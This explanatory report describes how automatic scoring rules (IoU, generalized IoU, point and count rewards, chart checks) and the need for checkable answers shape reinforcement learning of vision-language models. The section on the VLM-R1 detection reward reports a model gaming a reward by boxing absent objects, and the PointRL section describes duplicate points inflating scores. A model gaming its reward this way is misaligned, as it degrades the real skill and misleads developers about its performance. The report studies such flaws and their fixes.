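# How Automatic Scoring Shapes the Visual Skills of Vision-Language Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

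## How a vision-language model learns from scored answers

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts and scanned documents, find buttons on a screen, count objects, describe photographs and comment on page layouts. Developers now train many of them partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question about an image, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program often computes the reward by comparing the answer with a stored correct one.

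Such a program can score a count or a box drawn around a car, but it cannot directly score whether a description picks out what matters in a photograph or whether a critique of a poster is apt. Developers want one model to have all of these skills, and the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) produce them all, so training on the scorable skills may well affect the others. Most of the evidence about these effects comes from open models. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the strongest systems come from proprietary pipelines with undisclosed training data and reward designs. Even for Qwen3-VL, whose parameters anyone can download, Alibaba did not release the reinforcement learning code or data.

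### From pretraining to reward

STEP3-VL-10B, a small open model from the Chinese company StepFun, has a typical design. An image encoder with 1.8 billion parameters turns the picture into lists of numbers. A module called the projector compresses those lists and passes them to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token across 1.2 trillion tokens from web pages with pictures, exam questions, scanned books, and about 400 million samples of counting and grounding, which means marking the thing a phrase refers to with a box or point in the image. In supervised fine-tuning, it then imitated example answers written by a stronger internal model. The last stage was 1,400 rounds of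 reinforcement learning, which changed only the language model and left the image encoder frozen. Any visual improvement in that stage therefore came from better use of the information the encoder already provided.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade what the model writes, while supervised fine-tuning needs complete example answers for the model to imitate. Sarch and colleagues compared the two methods on their own training set of 600,000 visual questions. Before this training, their model averaged 52.4 across 30 benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 52.8, and reinforcement learning raised it to 57.2. On charts and text in images, fine-tuning lowered the score from 57.6 to 52.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.9. The comparison may overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning, because many stored answers in the set are just a number, letter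 or name, which leaves little to imitate. Still, the results help explain why developers add reinforcement learning as the last stage.

### One update, step by step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program check supplies the reward. The check uses fixed rules to compare the model's answer with a stored correct answer, without asking a model to judge it. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the simplest version for images, in which the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise.

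A training algorithm then converts the rewards into changes to the model's parameters. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics. The older method, proximal policy optimization, which StepFun still used, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by omitting that network. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often draw far more answers per question because an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

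Suppose an image shows a shelf of mugs, the question asks how many there are, and the stored answer is 7. The model writes five answers, each with some reasoning, which end in 7, 6, 7, 8 and 6. The rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.4. The spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from 0.4, which comes to 0.49. Each answer then gets an advantage:

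advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

The two right answers each get an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22, and the three wrong ones each get (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with a cap on how much one update can change these probabilities. If only one of the five answers had been right, its advantage would have been +2 and that of the others −0.5, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare.

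*DyCo-RL* (2026) notes that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it reads a value from the image or draws a conclusion from earlier text. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether the model misread the image or read it correctly and reasoned badly, a problem that *MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls "reward blindness". A score of 1 is ambiguous too. If the model overlooks one mug and counts another twice, it still arrives at the correct count of 7, and training reinforces both mistakes.

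### Why some questions teach nothing

If all five answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all five are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for rewards of 1 and 0. One GRPO step on a question equals the group's spread multiplied by the difference between two directions of change, one favoring the right answers and one favoring the wrong ones. With k right answers out of G, the spread is √(k(G − k)) / G. It peaks when the group divides evenly and vanishes when the group is unanimous. (Their proof covers the reward's part of the first step and leaves out the cap on updates.)

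How often a group is mixed depends on p, the model's chance of answering that question correctly. All G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance p of a right answer | 5 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
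| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The formula is symmetrical, so the model learns as little from a question it gets right 98 percent of the time as from one it gets right 2 percent of the time. Larger groups help when p is between 0 and 1, but at p = 0 every answer is wrong, so no group size produces a contrast.

Barren questions are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 text mathematics problems with recorded success rates for one language model, and found that 44 percent would yield no signal with groups of eight. In GRPO runs on mathematics and logic, *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found that only 37 to 53 percent of groups were mixed when questions were drawn uniformly. *VL-Rethinker* (2025) provides the only measurement here from a vision-language model. As its 72-billion-parameter model trained, the share of examples with a nonzero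 advantage fell from about 40 percent to below 20 percent.

The model can still change when the advantage is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and that this penalty applies even when the rewards tie. The model learns nothing about the question from the penalty, though, and some visual recipes, including Vero's, remove it.

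Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the starting model can already do at least occasionally, though a model can still improve greatly on a task where it starts with a very low score. When Sarch and colleagues trained a model that had only been pretrained, its score on a benchmark of finding objects in aerial photographs rose from about 2 to 42. Presumably, easier grounding questions produced groups of answers with different scores from early on, and what the model learned from them carried over to the harder questions. Partial credit for imperfect boxes would also have helped, because five imperfect boxes rarely all get the same score.

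### Where the reward can come from

GRPO does the same arithmetic on scores from any source, but the signals available for scoring a visual behavior range from reliable to nearly absent.

The most reliable way to score an answer is to check it with a program. For example, one task in Vero's training data is to draw boxes around the surveillance cameras in an image. A program matches the model's boxes to the stored ones and scores how well they fit. Nine of Vero's ten reward types use rules like this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists three advantages of such programs: they return the same score every time, take very little compute to run, and have fewer flaws for the model to exploit than a learned reward does.

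A judge model with a reference answer comes below it. A judge model is a language model or vision-language model that a developer prompts to grade answers. If a question about a scientific diagram calls for a sentence of explanation, correct answers can be worded in many ways, and a program that compares strings would reject most of them. For general visual questions, StepFun therefore used GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, to compare answers with the reference, because it can recognize equivalent answers in different forms. GPT-OSS-120B does not take images, so it has to rely on the reference text instead of the image. *V-Rubrics* (2026) combines such a comparison with a rubric, a list of separate criteria on which a judge scores the same answer.

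Without a reference answer, the score depends on the grader's own standard. This is usually the case for open requests about a photograph, such as what makes it striking. The grader may be a judge model or a preference reward model, which developers train on comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training on such graders as still the predominant approach where nobody can check quality directly. StepFun did this training in a separate phase after RLVR, using prompts chosen because they had no checkable answer. Its preference model compared each new answer with one from a stronger model, though the stronger model's answer could also be wrong.

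The quality of these graders matters especially in GRPO because dividing by the spread of the scores removes their scale. Suppose a judge gives five descriptions 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10. The advantages are −0.5 four times and +2 once, the same as for four wrong counts and one right one. If the judge gave the extra point arbitrarily, training still pushes the model toward that description as strongly as it would toward the correct count.

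A skill is in the weakest position when the model learns it only by imitation. StepFun's pretraining data included 700,000 detailed captions of app and desktop screens, which describe the layout and what each region does. The StepFun report mentions no reward for captioning a screen. The model copied good examples, and later training affected its captions only as a side effect of work on other tasks.

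A task can move up this ranking if someone reformulates it. Wang and colleagues write long chains of visual questions that each end in one number, so a program can grade a whole chain by checking that number. *What Broke & Why* recommends making tasks verifiable whenever possible, but this may not work for every task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, distinguishes tasks that would have a definite answer given enough context from tasks where correctness depends on taste or on the reader. A question about a blurred chart is the first kind, and much of design critique is the second. Tasks of the second kind can still have better and worse answers, so the distinction limits grading against a stored answer more than it limits training.

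### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made the best-known version of the general claim in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei writes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The essay lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Drawing a box around a car has all five. Counting mugs has only the first four if the reward is either 1 or 0. Critiquing a poster arguably lacks the first. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks.

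The mixed-group formula provides a mechanism for part of the law, since a graded reward produces fewer ties and so leaves more usable questions. Wei's own evidence is weaker. Wei observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed and that most of these are easy to verify, but also concedes that benchmarks lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Results on checkable benchmarks cannot show how well AI does on tasks that can't be checked. The law's requirement of a low-noise check may also be too strict, since *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards. The word "proportional" in the law is best read figuratively.

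Applied to visual skills, verifier's law bears on whether scored skills improve and whether unscored skills improve less. It does not explain why an unscored skill would become worse than it was in the starting model. That would need another cause, such as updates for counting that disturb parameters the model also uses for description. If a model gains ten points on charts and one on captions, its skills have become more uneven, but neither has declined. Only a comparison with the starting model can distinguish this from a decline.

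Wang and colleagues' results show that a single training run can improve one skill and leave others almost unchanged. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model by RLVR on mathematics problems. Its score on MathVision, a test of mathematics with figures, rose from 62.0 to 73.7. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and invented content, went from 66.5 to 66.6, and its score on MLVU, a test of long videos, went from 77.9 to 77.7, a drop too small to mean much. The run did not train the skills in the last two tests, but a program can still score them. Measuring changes in skills such as description or design critique requires a human or a judge model, so the results are least certain for these skills, which are the ones most at issue.

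## How programs score boxes, points, counts and charts

A scoring program compares the model's answer with a stored one and does not use the image, so the reward depends on the comparison rule. Developers have chosen quite different rules for the same task, and under GRPO a small difference between rules can change which answers training reinforces.

### One object, one box

A box is four numbers: the x and y coordinates of its top left corner, then those of its bottom right corner. The usual way to compare two boxes is intersection over union (IoU):

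IoU = area the boxes share / area they cover together

IoU is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Suppose the stored box around a mug is (100, 100, 200, 200) and the model outputs (120, 110, 220, 210). Each box has an area of 10,000 square pixels. They share a region 80 pixels wide and 90 high, or 7,200 square pixels, so together they cover 20,000 − 7,200 = 12,800. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,800 = 0.5625.

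Three published rules turn IoU into a reward. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a report on a Tencent model, gives full credit for an IoU of 0.5 or more and credit in proportion to the IoU below that. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for an IoU of 0.7 or more, a reward equal to the IoU between 0.4 and 0.7, and no reward below 0.4. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026), which trained models to recognize farm pests and animal species, gives a reward equal to the IoU at every value, provided the model also names the object correctly.

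| IoU of the model's box | Youtu-VL | Köksal and Alatan | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | partial credit | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5625 (the mug) | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Under GRPO, a rule's effect on a box depends on the other boxes in the group. Suppose the model draws five boxes around the mug, with IoUs of 0.52, 0.5625, 0.66, 0.78 and 0.90. Youtu-VL's rule gives all five a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more about placing this box. A low threshold for full credit therefore ends training on a box once the model's attempts are all roughly right. Under either of the other rules, the 0.5625 box falls below the group's average and gets an advantage of about −0.9.

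Proportional credit has the opposite weakness. If the five IoUs all lie between 0.90 and 0.92, dividing by the group's tiny spread turns differences of about a pixel into full-sized advantages, even though the person who drew the stored box may not have been that accurate. *Youtu-VL* describes one remedy, discarding any group whose rewards vary too little. Köksal and Alatan justify their stepped rule with an earlier ablation (a comparison that changes one part of a method at a time), in which it gave more stable and balanced results across benchmarks. In their own runs, the rule worked with very little data. After training on 128 examples, 44 of them boxes, their 2-billion-parameter model reached an IoU of 0.5 on 51.7 percent of objects in a satellite test, up from 9.5 percent.

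IoU measures error relative to the size of the object, so an error of a few pixels lowers the score more for a small object than for a large one. If a mug is 10 pixels wide and high, a box that is off by 2 pixels in one direction and 1 in the other also scores 0.5625. In the surveillance camera example from Vero's training data, one stored box is only 9 units wide and 7 high on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. A box of the right size that is off by two units in each direction has an IoU of 0.38, which fails a threshold of 0.5. *VideoSeg-R1* (2025), a method for picking out objects in video, adds a reward that a box earns only if its coordinates lie within 10 pixels of the stored ones, whatever the object's size. The earlier mug box fails that test, since its coordinates are off by 20, 10, 20 and 10 pixels, but it passes the same method's IoU test at 0.5.

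IoU also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A box that cuts off 44 percent of the mug has an IoU of about 0.56, and a box that contains the whole mug and a lot of table can have the same IoU. Someone who wants to crop the mug out of the picture would much prefer the larger box. If the image has two mugs and the model draws a perfect box around the wrong one, it scores 0, the same as a box around a blank part of the wall.

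### When the boxes do not touch

Rezatofighi and colleagues, in *Generalized Intersection over Union* (2019), addressed one defect of IoU, which is that it stays at 0 however far apart two boxes are. Their measure uses the smallest box that encloses both:

generalized IoU = IoU − (area of the enclosing box outside both boxes / area of the enclosing box)

For the mug, the enclosing box is (100, 100, 220, 210), with an area of 13,200. The two boxes cover 12,800 of it and leave 400 empty, so generalized IoU is 0.5625 − 400 / 13,200, or about 0.53. The correction is small when boxes overlap well, but it distinguishes near misses from far ones. A box of the right size gets −0.05 if it starts 10 pixels past the mug's right edge and −0.67 if it starts 400 pixels past it, whereas plain IoU gives 0 in both cases.

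Rezatofighi and colleagues wanted to train detectors by following the slope of IoU directly, which doesn't work where IoU stays flat at 0. GRPO doesn't follow the slope of the reward, but it has a different problem there because if all five boxes miss, they tie at 0 and the group gives no training signal. Generalized IoU breaks the tie by giving the nearest miss the highest score. Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses generalized IoU as the reward for boxes and scales it from 0 to 1, like all its rewards.

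Dividing the shared part by the combined whole also works for things other than boxes. Xiaomi applies it to video, where the model gives the start and end of an event. If the event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 12 to 24, the two spans share 8 of the 14 seconds they cover together, so the reward is 0.57. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies it to lists of categories, so naming two of the three things in a picture gives a reward of two thirds.

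### Many objects

When a question asks for every mug on a shelf, the program must first match predicted boxes to stored ones. Vero uses Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Park and colleagues use a simpler greedy method, which pairs the predicted box and stored box with the highest IoU, sets them aside and repeats.

Greedy and Hungarian matching can pair boxes differently when objects are close together. Suppose two people stand side by side, and the model's box A has an IoU of 0.60 with the left person and 0.55 with the right person, while box B has 0.50 with the left person and 0.07 with the right person. The greedy method pairs A with the left person, which leaves B with the right person, for a total of 0.67. Hungarian matching pairs A with the right person and B with the left person, for a total of 1.05. When objects are well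 apart, the two methods give the same result.

The program then has to account for unmatched boxes. Park and colleagues divide the total matched IoU by the number of predicted or stored boxes, whichever is larger. If there are three mugs and the model finds two of them with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 1.4 / 3, or 0.47. If it also predicts three boxes that contain no mug, the reward falls to 1.4 / 5, or 0.28. *VideoSeg-R1* divides by the same number but counts each match with an IoU above 0.5 as 1, so the rewards in these two cases would be 2/3 and 2/5.

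Deng and colleagues' formula for detection lacks this protection. It averages IoU over only the good matches and gives a reward of 1 if that average exceeds 0.5. As written, a model gets the full reward if it finds one mug out of ten, or if it surrounds the right box with fifty wrong ones. The flaw probably did little harm in their experiments, because their detection data came from RefCOCO, where a phrase normally refers to one object.

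A per-image reward also ignores how often each category appears in the training set, so common categories dominate the updates. Park and colleagues found that plain GRPO did not reliably improve the recognition of rare species and sometimes left it worse than supervised fine-tuning had. Their method, TARS, keeps the same reward but enlarges the advantages for categories that are both rare and poorly recognized. If a pest appears in a fifth as many images as the average category and the fine-tuned model gets it wrong 80 percent of the time, its raw weight is 5 × 0.8 = 4 in the simplest setting. TARS divides this weight by the median across categories and raises any result below 1 to 1. TARS improved results for rare categories on all four of their benchmarks.

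### How a model gamed the detection reward

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what happens when the reward does not penalize extra boxes. Shen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to detect objects from a list in the prompt, using mean average precision as the reward. This standard measure for detectors combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects found), and averages the result over categories. To teach the model to say when an object is absent, they added one to three descriptions of absent objects to each list.

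The reward came from the official evaluation code for COCO, a widely used detection dataset. That code skips any category that has no stored box in the image. If a picture shows two dogs and no cats, and the model draws two perfect boxes around the dogs and two more around imaginary cats, the cat boxes are ignored and the reward is still a perfect 1. The model learned to report every category on the list, often several times over. Its answers grew much longer during training, especially in runs without the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

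The test score was also mean average precision, but calculated over a whole collection of images. Every category appears somewhere in the collection, so boxes drawn for objects that aren't in an image counted as errors, even though the same formula had rewarded them in training.

Shen and colleagues corrected the reward by multiplying it by min(1, number of stored boxes / number of predicted boxes). The answer with two dogs and two cats that aren't in the image now gets 0.5.

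| Model | Mean average precision, COCO subset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| Trained with the plain reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| Trained with the penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

With the plain reward, the model was worse at detection than before training, even though the reward scored detection. It drew false boxes without finding more real objects. With the penalty, the model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes. Precision rose more than recall, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the penalty making the model more cautious. *Youtu-VL* closes the same loophole differently, by counting every box for an absent category as an error.

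### Points

A click on a screen needs only a point, which programs usually score by checking whether it falls inside the stored box. Both Vero and Xiaomi use this check. It suits the task because any spot on a button is as good as any other. It works less well for objects that fill little of their boxes. The box around a broom leaning diagonally against a wall is mostly wall, so a click on the wall can count as a hit. The check also gives a near miss the same 0 as a wild one.

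Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PointRL*, designed a more detailed reward for points. A point inside the target scores 1. A point outside it, at a distance of d pixels from the nearest edge, scores

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is 40 pixels for most tasks. At 10 pixels this gives 0.97, which is far too generous for a click that missed. The program therefore caps the score of any point outside the target, at 0.70 if the target has an exact outline, 0.55 if it has only a box, and 0.35 if its location is less certain. At 80 pixels the score is down to 0.14.

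If the instruction is to point to every mug, Hungarian matching pairs points with mugs, and the program computes two scores. The local score is the average of two fractions: the total matched credit divided by the number of points, and the same credit divided by the number of mugs. The global score multiplies three terms: the credit per mug, a count term and a duplicate term. The count term is

exp(−1.2 × extra points / mugs − 3.0 × missing points / mugs)

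so that a missing point costs more than an extra one. The duplicate term is the share of pairs of points that lie at least 5 pixels apart. The reward is the average of the local and global scores. Here is what it gives for four mugs that stand far apart:

| Answer | Local score | Global score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point on each of the four mugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four correct points and one on the wall | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
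| Three correct points | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Three correct points, one of them given twice | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The last two rows show that a model that has found only three mugs scores higher by repeating one of its points than by stopping, because the repeat makes the count correct. Su and colleagues block this with a separate rule that caps the reward at 0.3 when several points land on the same target. They added another cap for instructions that come with a point already in the image, such as "Point to the face of the person that the current point is on." A model can earn some credit for being near the face by staying close to the given point, so answers that do this and miss the target get at most 0.25.

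Training with this reward on 1,647 examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on PointArena, a test of pointing, from 56.1 to 65.6 percent. The test is stricter than the reward because it requires every point to be on target and the number of points to be correct. Counting tasks improved the most, from 47.4 to 60.7 percent, and spatial relations the least, from 69.2 to 71.3 percent. Su and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint per configuration and do not claim that differences between categories are statistically significant. The comparison also tests their whole training recipe, including the data, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

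### Counts

The simplest check for a count is an exact match. *Youtu-VL* uses it for small counts and gives partial credit by relative error for large ones. One simple version of such credit is

1 − |answer − stored count| / stored count

A crowd of 120 people that the model counts as 118 then earns 0.98, where an exact match would give 0.

Partial credit can have little effect when counts are small. In the earlier example of a shelf with 7 mugs, the answers 7, 6, 7, 8 and 6 would receive rewards of 1, 0.86, 1, 0.86 and 0.86 under this formula. After GRPO divides by the spread, the advantages are +1.22 for the correct answers and −0.82 for the wrong ones, the same as under exact matching.

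Exact matching and partial credit differ when no answer is right. If the model answers 6, 6, 8, 5 and 9 for a picture of 7 mugs, exact matching gives five zeros and no training signal. Partial credit gives the answers 6, 6 and 8 an advantage of +0.82 each, so training reinforces three wrong counts. Reinforcing an answer of 118 for a crowd of 120 people moves the model in the right direction. But a model that counts 6 of the 7 mugs has missed one it could have found, so it is doubtful that training should make that answer more likely. This may be why Youtu-VL treats small and large counts differently.

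A developer can catch counting errors that cancel out by having the model show its work in a form that a program can check along with the total. For example, Su and colleagues' pointing tasks require the model to put a point on each object. Youtu-VL can also mark each object before giving the total, but its reward table lists only a check on the count.

### Charts and text

Most chart questions have a number or a label as the answer. To score numbers, Sarch and colleagues use Math-Verify, a program that parses mathematical expressions and so treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. They also include an optional tolerance, because a bar often ends between two gridlines and nobody can read its value exactly.

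The tolerance has to be optional because it would mark wrong answers as correct on other questions. With a margin of 5 percent and a stored value of 42, the program accepts anything from 39.9 to 44.1, which is reasonable for reading the height of a bar. If the question is in which year sales peaked and the stored answer is 2015, the program would accept any year from 1915 to 2115 with the same margin.

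A numeric tolerance doesn't help when the model reads the chart correctly but reports the value in another form. Suppose a chart's axis shows revenue in millions of dollars, a bar ends at 3.2, and the stored answer is 3.2. If the model answers 3,200,000, the check marks it wrong, even though the model read both the bar and the axis label correctly. If the other four answers in its group are 3.2, training makes the model less likely to answer 3,200,000. The model then learns to write values the way the stored answers do, along with learning to read charts.

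Exact matching can also reject correct labels. Vero's string check ignores formatting differences but otherwise requires the exact words. One question in its training data shows a bird and asks what kind it is, with "Seagull" as the stored answer. If the bird is a herring gull and the model says so, its answer is more precise than the stored one but fails an exact match. Another Vero check accepts any answer from a list of equivalents, but someone has to think of them in advance.

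When a model must turn a longer text, such as a scanned page, into structured text, almost every attempt would fail an exact-match test. *Youtu-VL* instead uses edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A common score divides this number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. If an invoice reads "Total: 1,250" and the model writes "Total 1,250", one edit in 12 characters gives a score of 0.92. Writing "Total: 1,260" also scores 0.92, although the missing colon is harmless and the wrong digit changes the bill. An otherwise accurate copy of a table also loses points if its rows are in a different order.

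Tencent uses exact matching to score the text that Youtu-VL locates in an image, but a language model checks Youtu-VL's answers to chart questions against the stored ones. In science and mathematics, the language model checks an answer only when fixed rules fail to confirm it.

### Ten scorers in one recipe

A developer who trains all these skills together has to send each question to the right scorer. To measure how much this matters, Sarch and colleagues trained one model with their full set of scorers and another with Math-Verify for everything. On charts and text, the two models scored almost the same, 61.9 and 61.4. On grounding, counting and visual search, the model trained with the full set scored 55.0 and the other scored 51.0. This is unsurprising, since Math-Verify is designed to compare mathematical expressions and scores boxes poorly. The largest gap by far was in captioning and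 following instructions, which accounted for about two thirds of the difference in the overall average.

Vero bases 80 percent of the reward on the answer's score and 20 percent on the required format, such as putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. A length penalty grows over the last 2,048 tokens before the limit, where it reaches −1, enough to cancel a perfect score. When every answer in a group is wrong but some are better formatted, the format reward makes their rewards differ, and training reinforces only the formatting. Neither Xiaomi nor Park and colleagues use a format reward.

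| Vero's reward type | What the scorer compares | Score | Pure program check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Answer and stored text, after normalization | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Multiple choice | Chosen letter and stored letter | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Numeric | Parsed values, with optional tolerance | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| List string match | Answer and a list of accepted texts | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Ordering | Two sequences, with reduced credit for the right items in the wrong order | 0 to 1 | Yes |
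| Web action | Fields for the action, its target and any typed value | Share of fields correct | Yes |
| Grounding | Boxes paired by Hungarian matching, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Clicking | Point and stored box | In effect 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Instruction following | Answer and a list of formal constraints, such as length or keywords | Share of constraints met | Yes |
| Judge model | Answer and an optional reference, graded by a language model | 0 to 1 | No |

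Eight of the nine program checks measure the distance between a short answer and a stored correct answer (or a few equivalent ones), sometimes with only two possible values. The ninth, instruction following, uses stored requirements instead of a correct answer, so it can score free writing, but only on its form. For example, if the instruction is to write a caption of under 20 words that includes the word "beach", a caption that meets both conditions gets full marks from this check even if the photograph shows a parking lot.

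## How the need for a checkable answer selects the training questions

Each of these scorers works only on questions whose stored answers are in a form it can check, so after building the scorers, a developer must find such questions. Sarch and colleagues document their search in enough detail to show which questions are excluded by the need for a checkable answer.

### From 250 datasets to 59

The team started with more than 250 candidate datasets. They first dropped datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, most of those with small images, and those with yes-or-no or other two-way questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time. About 100 datasets remained. The team then read about 50 examples from each and kept the 59 datasets that met three conditions: fewer than 5 percent of the annotations were wrong, each question had a single verifiable answer, and the answer's format worked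 with the reward functions.

The need for a checkable answer therefore explains only part of the reduction. The first screening removed roughly 150 of the discarded datasets, mostly for other reasons. Only the last 40 or so failed a stage that tested for a checkable answer, and some of those may have failed because of annotation errors.

Next, a large Qwen3-VL model checked each individual question and its image for five possible problems: the image had nothing to do with the question, the question was vague, it was not in English, it had no single objectively correct answer in the visible content, or it required more numerical precision than the image could support. Any one flag removed the question. Some of the removed questions were plainly defective. One asked for a share of a pie chart that had no percentage labels, yet the stored answer was 20.76%. Another showed a cemetery and asked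 when "the place" was created, which could mean the cemetery, its tower or any gravestone.

The instructions for the fourth flag also exclude any question that has several plausible answers for the same picture. That rule would remove "What makes this photograph striking?", a good question that has no single correct answer to check against.

A second language model then sorted the stored answers into option letters, numbers and short texts, and the team dropped whatever fit none of these. They dropped "AC = 4, BD = 4" because it contains two values, and "Isosceles triangle" because a descriptive phrase may need semantic matching (recognizing that two differently worded answers mean the same thing). Whether a triangle is isosceles is objective, so the team dropped that question because of the scorer's limits.

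The team also removed requests such as "Please describe this photo" from datasets with several annotators per question. One of these datasets is VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about images. A description is one of the most natural things for a blind person to want, but a photo has no single correct description to check answers against.

This filtering had mixed measured benefits. Question filtering raised the score on spatial tasks from 56.3 to 58.2 but lowered the score on science and mathematics from 45.4 to 43.6. Answer filtering raised the score on knowledge and recognition from 62.5 to 64.6 and barely changed the scores in the other two categories it was tested on. None of these tests covered captioning, so they don't measure what a model might have learned from the discarded open questions.

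### The exempt category

Sarch and colleagues exempted one category, captioning and instruction following, from the rule against answers that need semantic matching. They included it to preserve the model's ability to chat about images. It is one of six equal categories in the 600,000-sample training set, and its 100,000 samples come about equally from six datasets.

A judge model alone scores four of these datasets, which consist of captions and open questions. A program alone scores the fifth, where each prompt has one to ten formal constraints. The score for the sixth is the average of a program's score and a judge's. A judge alone therefore scores the answers for about 67,000 samples, or 11 percent of the whole set, and a program scores the rest, either alone or with a judge.

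The category's one-sixth share is also less well tested than the others. Sarch and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the training among categories and found that equal shares worked best, but their comparison included only the other five categories.

### What other developers check

Vero's mixture is broad compared with earlier open recipes. Sarch and colleagues describe two of these, OpenMMReasoner and VL-Rethinker, as focused primarily on visual mathematics. ByteDance had a similar emphasis in part of its training. Its *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes over one million image problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, most of them in mathematics, chosen because such questions "usually have unique and verifiable answers". School exercises are convenient because they come with answer keys, and both ByteDance and Xiaomi used them.

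The need for a checkable answer also excludes some mathematics problems. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, Xiaomi removed problems that ask for a proof when it assembled its 80,000 visual reasoning questions. A proof can be right or wrong, but it has no short final answer for a program to compare.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI chose whole tasks this way. For video, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) contrasts captioning, which is hard to evaluate strictly, with temporal grounding (finding when an event happens), which has clear right and wrong answers. In one run, Zhipu combined a carefully tuned check for science and mathematics with weaker checks for other image questions. After 150 steps, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing and scores on benchmarks in those subjects fell sharply. Zhipu concluded that one weak check can ruin training in every domain. If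 that holds generally, adding a poorly scored task puts the well-scored ones at risk, so developers have a strong incentive to leave it out.

Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL with two stages of reinforcement learning, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) calls Reasoning RL and General RL. Reasoning RL covers tasks that rules or code can check, such as mathematics, grounding and visual puzzles. General RL adds captioning, document parsing and general questions, and uses a mixture of rules and judge models for scoring. Alibaba also discarded queries that were "not readily verifiable" from the supervised fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuning involves no reward. It can't have applied this filter very literally, because General RL took its tasks from the fine-tuning phase and those tasks include captioning.

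The table compares the four recipes. "Not listed" means the developer names no reward for the task, though general requests may still include examples of it.

| Visual task | Vero | MiMo-VL | GLM-4.5V | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science with figures | Program | Program | Program or judge | Program |
| Boxes and points | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Counting | Program | Program | Not listed | Program |
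| Charts, documents and text in images | Program | Not listed | Program or judge | Program or judge |
| Video | Not included | Program, for the timing of events | Program or judge | Not listed |
| Captions and other open requests | Judge | Preference model | Preference model | Judge |
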